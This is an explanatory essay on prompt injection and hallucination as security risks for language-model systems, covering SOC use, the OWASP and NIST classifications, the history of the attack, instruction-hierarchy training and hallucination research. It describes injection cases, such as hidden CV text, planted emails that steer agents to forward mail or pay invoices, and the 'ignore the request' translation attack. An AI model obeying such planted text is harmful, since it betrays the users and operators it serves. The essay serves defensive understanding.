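# Prompt injection and hallucination as operational security risks for language-model systems

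## What are prompt injection and hallucination?

Prompt injection and hallucination are two problems that affect large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In casual conversation, either one is mostly a nuisance. They became security problems when organisations connected models to email, company files and security alerts, and let some models act on that information.

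### What goes into a model and what comes out

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes this as how the now predominant family of models, which includes GPT and LLaMA, works. The process has no step that checks whether a sentence is true.

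The text a language model responds to usually comes from several sources. The operator, meaning the organisation that builds or runs the application, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before everything else. The user types a request, and software may then add material from elsewhere. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a financial assistant. The system prompt tells the assistant to be helpful and concise, the user asks about a company's earnings, and the software retrieves the company's results announcements from a database and adds them to the same input. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and NIST attributes many of these applications' security weaknesses to this.

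Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input so that it can base its answer on them. A tool is a function outside the model that the model's output can trigger, such as searching the web, using an email account or running a command. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. In a loop, the software prompts the model, reads the output to see which tool to call and with what inputs, calls it, and includes the result in the next prompt. An agent that has to reschedule a meeting might read a calendar, find a clash, open an email thread and draft a reply. Some of the results fed back to the model contain text written by other people.

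### The security operations centre

Both failures matter a good deal in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Habibzadeh and colleagues divide its work into detection, analysis and response. In detection, firewalls, operating systems and network sensors raise alerts about suspicious activity. Many of these alerts pass through a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs, raises alerts and lets analysts search them.

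Analysis starts with triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. Junior analysts, usually called Tier 1, do most of the triage. They pass harder cases to Tier 2 for a full investigation. Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for intruders that no alert has detected, and Tier 4 is management. In the response phase, the team contains the attack, removes the attacker and restores the affected systems, often with software that follows a prepared list of steps.

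Triage can produce false positives, where harmless activity is judged to be an attack, and false negatives, where a real attack is judged harmless. SOCs get so many false positives that tired analysts start to miss real attacks. The survey cites estimates that labour takes 80% of SOC budgets and that the world is short of between 1.8 and 4 million security professionals. The wide range suggests that nobody knows the number very well, but it is easy to see why a machine that reads alerts is attractive. However, attackers write some of what such a machine would read, including file names, the subject lines of phishing emails and the contents of web requests that end up in the logs.

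### One example of each

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to approve the application. If the model follows that instruction, the recruiter sees a recommendation and has no reason to suspect that the candidate wrote it.

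This is indirect prompt injection, where the text sits in material the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the text. A direct attacker only needs to be able to query the model, whereas an indirect attacker needs control over something the model will read later, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is in many cases the model's own user, who only asked for a summary.

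As an example of hallucination, suppose someone asks a chatbot when the local library closes on a public holiday. The model has no timetable, but it answers "4 p.m." in the same tone it would use for a correct answer. The person walks over and finds the door locked. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, sketches a workplace example in which a coding assistant, told to file a ticket for anything that looks broken, reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an on-call engineer loses three hours to it.

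Prompt injection requires someone to plant text, whereas hallucination can occur without anyone causing it. The person who plants the text need not be malicious. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the definition from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) also covers a legitimate user whose input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. An investigator can search for planted text and remove it, but an attacker can write another version and will keep the one that works. With hallucination, there is no planted text to find, but also no one trying to make it happen at the worst possible moment. An organisation can therefore learn something useful about hallucination from an average error rate, but rather little about injection, where a determined attacker needs to succeed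 only once.

Prompt injection and hallucination can look identical to the reader. Researchers have used indirect injection to make a model misreport its sources or omit some of them, and a user cannot tell from the resulting summary alone whether the model made a mistake or followed injected instructions.

Both risks depend on what people and programs do with the model's output. David C defines prompt injection partly by this step, in which developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI systems, makes nearly the same point about false output, saying the risk lies in whatever relies on it downstream. A recruiter who checks the output by opening the CV, or a library-goer who does so by phoning ahead, comes to little harm. Accepting a model's output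 without the checking that the task requires is usually called over-reliance. Developers build the same problem into programs whenever they pass a model's output straight into a command.

### What kind of harm each one does

Security professionals sort harm by which of three properties it damages: confidentiality (only the right people see information), integrity (data and systems stay correct), and availability (data and systems work when people need them). NIST sorts attacks on generative AI in much the same way, but it replaces confidentiality with "privacy" and adds misuse, a category for attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on a model.

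Prompt injection can compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. A planted email can breach confidentiality by causing a mail assistant to forward private messages to the attacker. A planted web page can compromise integrity by causing a chatbot to recommend a fraudulent product or an agent to carry out a task the attacker chose. Availability gets less attention, but researchers have shown that injected text can make a model do a long, pointless task before it answers, or stop it from using its search tool by saying the tool is not allowed.

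Hallucination is primarily an integrity problem, because people receive a false statement where they expected a true one. It also affects availability when someone acts on that statement. The Hacker News (2026) describes a SOC in which a model misreads normal network traffic as suspicious, and the team takes a working system offline in response to a threat that doesn't exist. The article also warns of invented remedies, such as confident advice to delete files or disable firewall rules. Disabling firewall rules is also the most likely way for a hallucination to lead to a breach of confidentiality. The hallucination does not itself send data to an attacker, but it can lead someone to remove the protection that keeps attackers out.

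### Jailbreaking and data poisoning

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to defeat the model's own safety rules, for example to obtain material that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST classes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as direct prompting attacks, but in an injection the user's text competes with higher-trust instructions such as the system prompt. The two overlap, because a user can override a system prompt with a jailbreak, and a planted document can use jailbreaking techniques. It helps to ask whose rules the text defeats. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount has got past the operator's instructions, while one who gets it to explain how to make a weapon has got past the developer's rules. Indirect injection should be easy to tell apart from jailbreaking, since the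 user is not the attacker.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while developers are training the model. The attacker needs control over some of the training data, and may get it cheaply. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy domains on the list and change what they serve. The result may be a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers bad behaviour in a model that otherwise seems normal. Because the poisoning is stored in the model's parameters, starting a new conversation doesn't remove it, whereas an ordinary injection lasts only as long as it remains in the input.

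Retrieval blurs this distinction. An attacker who slips a document into the database behind a RAG system has poisoned stored data without touching the model. NIST classifies this "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection, whereas OWASP's 2026 entry on poisoning, as Respan summarises it, extends to data that enters through retrieval. Long-term memory also blurs the distinction, because an injection written into an agent's memory persists into the next session. The same event may therefore appear under different names in incident counts from different bodies.

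### Where the official lists put them

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. The lists have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. Three of the entries directly concern prompt injection or hallucination. The one that covers hallucination, "Misinformation", also includes false output from other causes, such as biased data or an ambiguous request.

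| Entry | Rank in 2023 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Practitioners' vote and incident record, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Top of the vote; outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Vote and incidents point the same way |
| Misinformation | 9 (as "Overreliance") | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote; near the top on incidents |

The last column is new. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents received a quarter of the weight and the vote three quarters. OWASP explains the gap between the two rankings of prompt injection by saying that teams defend against it heavily, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would be just as low if attackers had seldom tried,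 or if victims had failed to trace their leaks to a planted sentence. The misinformation figure needs similar care, because Respan notes that some of the incidents came from a database of AI harms, where wrong answers are likely to be overrepresented. Still, it is striking that practitioners ranked misinformation so far below its place in the incident data.

Either failure can lead to a damaging action when a system has excessive agency. OWASP uses the term for a system that can take such actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused the output. The causes of excessive agency are too many functions, too many permissions and too little supervision. For example, a mail assistant may only need to read messages but also have permission to send them. A planted instruction or an invented fact could then cause it to write to the wrong person.

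OWASP now distinguishes between models that serve as components inside an application and models that act. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list for the second kind in December. Injection comes first on this list too, under the name "agent goal hijack". Hallucination has no entry of its own, but its effects appear under "cascading failures", where a false signal grows as it passes through a chain of automated steps, and under "human-agent trust exploitation", where a confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action. Most of the other entries concern what an attacker can abuse once agents have tools, credentials and memory and can communicate with one another. The tenth, "rogue agents", covers agents that conceal things or act on their own.

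NIST covers prompt injection and hallucination in separate documents. Its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning catalogues attacks, so it has detailed classes for direct and indirect prompt injection but none for errors that occur without an attacker. The Generative AI Profile covers hallucination under the term "confabulation". This risk-management guide listed twelve risks when NIST (2024) released it for public comment. A security team that worked only from the attack taxonomy would have no entry for hallucination in its risk register.

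The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy appears to be the current one, since the OECD's catalogue of AI policies still described it in an entry updated in May 2026. The agency's newer work is on security controls. Workshop slides from NIST (2026) list "control overlays", which adapt existing controls to AI systems, with separate versions for language models and for agents.

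## Why do models follow instructions hidden in what they read?

Models follow planted instructions because they receive an organisation's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens, and an ordinary model has no component that separates them. Developers can train a model to give some text more weight than other text, which helps a good deal but doesn't guarantee that the model will never follow a stranger's instructions. Database programmers have had a comparable guarantee for years, because parameterised queries keep input separate from commands.

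### How the attack got its name

Preamble, an AI security company, found the weakness in OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and emailed OpenAI about it on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September, but Riley Goodside had already posted examples of the attack on Twitter on 11 September. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, and the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something silly. GPT-3 did so, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain a trick.

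The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events, and Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* also credits Willison with the name. Within days, Twitter users were making a recruitment startup's bot reveal its instructions and accuse a US senator of being a serial killer, which required no programming skill.

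In these cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in text the model will read. They tested it on code-completion tools, applications they built themselves, and Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing's sidebar could read the page the user had open, and text hidden from the user on that page was enough to steer it. The researchers likened letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run a stranger's code.

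### What happens to the CV

In David C's example of the recruitment tool, the software extracts the text from the candidate's file. This text includes the hidden sentence, because converting a file to plain text usually removes the formatting that hides words from a person. The software then joins the recruiter's instruction and the CV into one prompt and splits it into tokens.

The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same numbers whether the recruiter's firm or the candidate wrote it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model splits words into tokens.

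The model then passes these numbers through many layers. In each one, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the text before it. At the position where the model is about to write its verdict, the result is a weighted sum, which Pant and colleagues split by who wrote the text:

$$h = \sum_{j \in \text{trusted}} \alpha_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{untrusted}} \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ contributes and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The second sum cannot be zero in a useful recruitment tool, because the model has to read the CV to score it. The candidate's work history and the hidden sentence both affect the output through that sum. The attack works if the hidden sentence raises the probability of a favourable verdict enough.

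Chat systems use special markers to show where each part of their input begins, such as a user's turn or a tool's result. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded the text. They then put ordinary user messages inside tool-result markers. If the models relied on the markers, the classifier should have answered "tool", but across four models it gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the injected commands that registered least as user text succeeded 2% of the time, while those that registered most succeeded 70% of the time. The models were mid-sized, and the largest commercial ones may do better, but the results explain why labelling web content has not been enough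 to stop models from following instructions hidden in it.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by building an SQL command around whatever name the visitor types. An attacker can type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by their own command, such as one that deletes the customer table. The database receives a single string and carries out both commands.

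In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. This fixes the structure of the command before the name is added, so the name can only be a value. However clever the attacker's text is, the database cannot execute it, and only searches for a person with that name and finds nobody.

This works because SQL has a grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a parser can use that grammar to separate code from data, and that natural language offers nothing equivalent. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a programmer who draws the same contrast. SQL injection comes from a syntax error, so correcting the syntax removes it, but a prompt injection such as the hidden sentence in the CV is grammatical English and contains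 no error to correct.

Willison hoped OpenAI would offer something like a parameterised query, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that one version of GPT-3 already had separate fields and was still vulnerable. The two fields existed only in the interface. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that the idea was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the models of the time.

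### What training does and does not do

Developers instead train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the chain of command. An early version of the Model Spec, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already told models to treat instructions in files and tool results as information by default.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions and trains a model on the ranking. System messages come first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. The rule starts with every possible response and goes down the ranking, keeping only the responses that comply with each source's instructions. If an instruction would rule out all the remaining responses, the model should ignore it.

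In training, a task might begin with a system message forbidding the model to reveal a PIN. A second model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the rule, checks whether it worked, and revises it. The model in training answers the final version several times, a short program grades each answer, and training makes the passing answers more likely. With GPT-5-Mini, this raised the share of responses that followed the higher-ranked rule from 63.8% to 88.2% on attacks by human testers. The model's win rate against an older one in ordinary chat fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

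This is a large improvement, but the grading program runs only during training. Once a company uses the model, nothing computes the set of permitted responses or rejects an answer outside it. Training makes the model more likely to obey the system message, but human attackers still succeeded about 12% of the time in those tests. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the model may miss an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reason correctly about the ranking but still write an answer that violates it.

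Willison argued in 2022 that protection against 99% of attacks would not be enough, because somebody would eventually find one that worked. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. A model may resist a whole family of attacks every time, or fall for one phrasing almost every time. The second case is worrying because an attacker can reuse the phrasing. Willison also noted that each new version of a model may need testing from scratch.

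### When the user wants the instructions followed

Even if a model could always identify who wrote each sentence, the problem would remain, because people often want it to follow instructions in a document. Someone may ask an agent to install a program by following the manual, or to deal with the requests in a colleague's email. A model that ignored every instruction outside the user's own message would be safe from indirect injection, but it would be of little use as an assistant.

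In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise an unpaid invoice that contains an instruction to pay it with the agent's payment tool. If the agent paid, the attack would have succeeded, because the user asked only for a summary. If the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice, following the same instruction could have been part of the task. The agent therefore can't tell from the invoice's wording alone whether the instruction is an attack.

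Ranking the sources does not solve this problem either. Under the rule Guo and colleagues describe, an agent may follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with those above it, and an instruction to pay an invoice is compatible with a request to summarise it. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) proposes a better test, under which outside content may guide how the agent does its task but cannot by itself authorise the agent to depart from it. That seems right, but it is still difficult to decide what the task includes, because people tend to give short, vague requests such as "sort out my inbox".

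Designers of detectors run into the same problem. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which uses a model to look for injections, needs explicit exceptions for instructions that the user's task requires. If the task is to read an email from Alice, its rules treat instructions in that email as harmless. This avoids many false alarms but doesn't help if someone has broken into Alice's account. With agent skills, which are files of instructions that people install to teach an agent a new job, the agent is meant to follow the whole document. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) observes that no separation between instructions and data is defined for these files.

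Attackers have noticed that ordinary-looking requests work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a planted email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which looked like a routine message about staff changes. In testing, it succeeded against ChatGPT half the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

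### Is a model an "inherently confusable deputy"?

David C argued in December 2025 that security teams should think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on behalf of a person who lacks them. The candidate can't put a CV on the shortlist, but the recruitment tool can, and the sentence hidden in the CV tricks the tool into doing so.

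Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority a request carries. A language model cannot reliably make that check, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises making injections less likely and less harmful, mainly by restricting what the surrounding software can do, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

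David C argues in one part of the post that the risk "can't be mitigated", and in another that there is a "good chance" it will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. The evidence better supports the second, weaker claim.

The absence of a boundary follows from the architecture. Pant and colleagues put this formally by imagining an observer who sees only a model's internal numbers and must guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, even the best possible observer is wrong with probability

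$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of numbers have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. Any overlap means some errors. Training can cover only a finite number of phrasings, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones, so they conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

The conclusion is sound as a statement about guarantees, but it does not prove that a working attack exists against every model, and the last step of the proof treats the two claims as the same. In the paper's own small experiment, both models refused all five injected requests. The property the paper studies is also narrower than safety from injection. It requires a model's decisions to stay the same when someone rewrites untrusted text without changing its meaning. A model that paid every invoice on request,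 however the request was worded, would meet that requirement and still be unsafe.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility proof, for wrappers, which are software that cleans up a model's input. The proof applies only to wrappers whose output changes smoothly with the input and that leave safe prompts unchanged, so it doesn't cover a recruitment system that can reject a suspicious CV.

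The claim that injection will never be fully mitigated is a forecast, and it depends partly on what developers build next. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which an outside program decides which tools the model may use. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the architecture that rotates the embeddings of data tokens so that they differ from those of instruction tokens. Developers can add it to an existing model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. Pant and colleagues count this as the separation their theorem requires, which seems generous because later layers can still mix the two kinds of text.

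The history of older flaws partly supports both optimists and pessimists. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, after many websites came to depend on databases without fixing the flaw. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the victims. Better defaults have since made the attack rare. Buffer overflows, in which data spills into memory that controls a program, had no fix as neat as the parameterised query for SQL injection. Pant and colleagues estimate that containing them took about three decades of partial measures.

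OpenAI's view is close to the NCSC's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its browser agent, compares injection to online scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI has some reason not to admit this about its own product, but the admission also lowers the standard customers will hold it to. By March 2026, OpenAI also expected that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee. Both claims could be true, because such a model could still sometimes be fooled. Companies already manage that risk with employees, for example by limiting the refunds they can give.

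The strongest evidence against the forecast would be a widely used model whose design prevents retrieved text from changing which actions it takes without permission, and which still does useful work with documents after years of attacks by people who adapt to it. Near-zero attack rates in some 2026 tests show that the odds can become very low, which matters greatly in practice, but they don't guarantee that the model will resist every attack. David C recommends controls outside the model because the model itself remains confusable, so the success of such a control would not refute the forecast. The forecast has no date, so no single year's results can prove it wrong. A more testable version would be that no general-purpose model will have a guarantee comparable to that of a parameterised query by, say, 2030.

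## Why do models state falsehoods, and how does that harm security?

OpenAI doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection, but it is more hopeful about hallucination. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, false statements are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Some facts are too rare in the training data for a model to learn, and others depend on context that the model doesn't have. Models often answer anyway, partly because most tests reward a guess over "I don't know".

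### Facts too rare to learn

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of why models state falsehoods in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a huge collection of text. The model learns grammar and spelling easily because the same patterns recur everywhere, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the text never mentions that birthday, the model can learn the format of a date but not the correct one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

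Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing writing statements with marking them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model marks them by accepting every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. A model that rarely wrote errors would also do well as a marker, but nobody can mark birthdays they have never seen. For any model pretrained on error-free text, the proof gives

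$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it wrongly marks as valid or invalid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that the model accepts. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

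As a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because the training data repeats them often.

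Security work depends on many facts that, like birthdays, have a recognisable format but can't be worked out from it. Examples include a file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents), an attacker's network address and the catalogue number of a vulnerability. A model can therefore write a convincing hash without ever having been given the real one.

The proof covers only pretraining, and it allows a model to avoid errors if its $\delta$ is large. For example, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates ordinary text poorly, so its $\delta$ is large. Later training could move a chatbot partway toward that behavior.

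### Missing context and other causes

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three invented an answer (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). A sensible colleague would have asked where the abbreviation came from, since the right expansion depends on it. A model also lacks context when an analyst asks whether a server normally contacts a certain address at night. No public text contains the answer, so unless the software supplies the company's own logs, the model can only describe what servers usually do.

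Some errors come from how a model represents text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives tokens such as "EEP" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and counted one D. Models also repeat mistakes that were in the training text.

### Why guessing pays

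Training after the first stage greatly reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues attribute what remains to the way models are tested. Developers compare models by their test scores, and most tests give credit only for correct answers, so a model can score higher by guessing than by leaving a question unanswered. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

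On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The incentive to guess is clearest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random pick sometimes scores. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on open questions, guessing improves the score only if the model has some idea of the answer. The effect is more direct when developers also train on a test. A common training method for the maths problems in GSM8K gives no reward to a response without the right number, so declining to answer earns the same as a wrong answer.

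Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what a mistake costs. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence the examiner wants. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If the model is 60% confident, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain and score 0. At 80% confidence, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. With no penalty, $t$ is zero, and any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

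The right confidence threshold depends on the use. A low threshold would be enough for suggesting where an analyst might search next, but a recommendation to disconnect the payroll server should require a very high one.

To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Judging from the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of the total. Its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the more reliable version lower. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the remedy raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

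Stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

### Is the scoring really to blame?

The experiment shows that a useful fix lowers accuracy scores. It doesn't show how much leaderboards influence developers, which is hard to tell from outside the companies. Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests that state a confidence threshold are less realistic, because people rarely state one when they ask a question.

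*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the incentive account. They argue that transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, capture associations between words rather than facts about the world. A transformer must always produce some continuation, and in their view it cannot detect when it lacks the relevant facts. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and training can make it more likely. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model could learn the phrase as a pattern, but deny that its use would depend on whether the model has the answer. The SimpleQA result counts against that claim. GPT-5-mini gave nearly as many correct answers as o4-mini and made far fewer errors, which would be odd if it abstained at random.

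Their evidence comes from tests of a "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. It prevented every false answer in those tests. This is a good argument for checking claims against a database, but it doesn't establish why the model makes false claims without the check.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found errors that missing knowledge cannot explain. They gave a description of a scientist that fitted two similar people, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked the model to choose. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in one version of the test. In many of these failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

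In another example from Hu and colleagues, a person wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to get there too, but many models recommend walking, perhaps because so much text connects short distances with walking. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, Gemini erred 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers. That is nearly the same as assuming that the model fails, so their tests are stronger evidence than the theorem. The tests add a cause to the account by Kalai and colleagues without refuting it.

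It is also hard to define what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is anything the source documents could contain. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a correct one about this morning's logs. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start, but in a real investigation someone still has to decide which statements are valid.

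### How often do current models make things up?

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, bases its rate only on the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is next at 8%, so a low rate evidently does not require much knowledge.

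Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in the same test, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as it appears to be, Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Despite its high accuracy, it still tends to guess when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models, led by Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above 0. The October 2026 edition removed questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference between the two scores.

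Developers' own figures need some caution. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, the stated hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the fixes gave its best estimate of the performance users would get. Astra's rate was well below Sol's in both versions, but a buyer would be mistaken to treat either of Astra's figures as a fixed property of the model.

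Academic tests mostly cover older or smaller models, but they make the effect of abstention easier to see. *KGHaluBench* (2026) contains questions about real entities, while *PhantomBench* (2026) covers concepts that do not exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (July 2026) gave 57 models the names of 200 invented microbes and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer.

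| Test | Hallucinations as a share of | A low rate | A high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KGHaluBench*, February 2026 | All questions | Llama 3.1 8B: 30% | Gemma 2 9B: 59% |
| *PhantomBench*, June 2026 | Questions about non-existent concepts | Llama 3.1 8B: 7% | Gemma 3: 73% |
| *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, July 2026 | Questions about invented species | GPT-5-nano: 0.5% | Llama 3.2 3B: 92% |

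Llama 3.1 8B does much better on one test than on another, so no single score describes it. In *KGHaluBench* it showed as much knowledge as Gemma 2 9B, and its lower hallucination rate came from declining more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were so cautious that each declined about half the questions. *PhantomBench* also found a drawback to caution, as the models that declined most often when asked about invented concepts also tended to decline more when asked about real ones.

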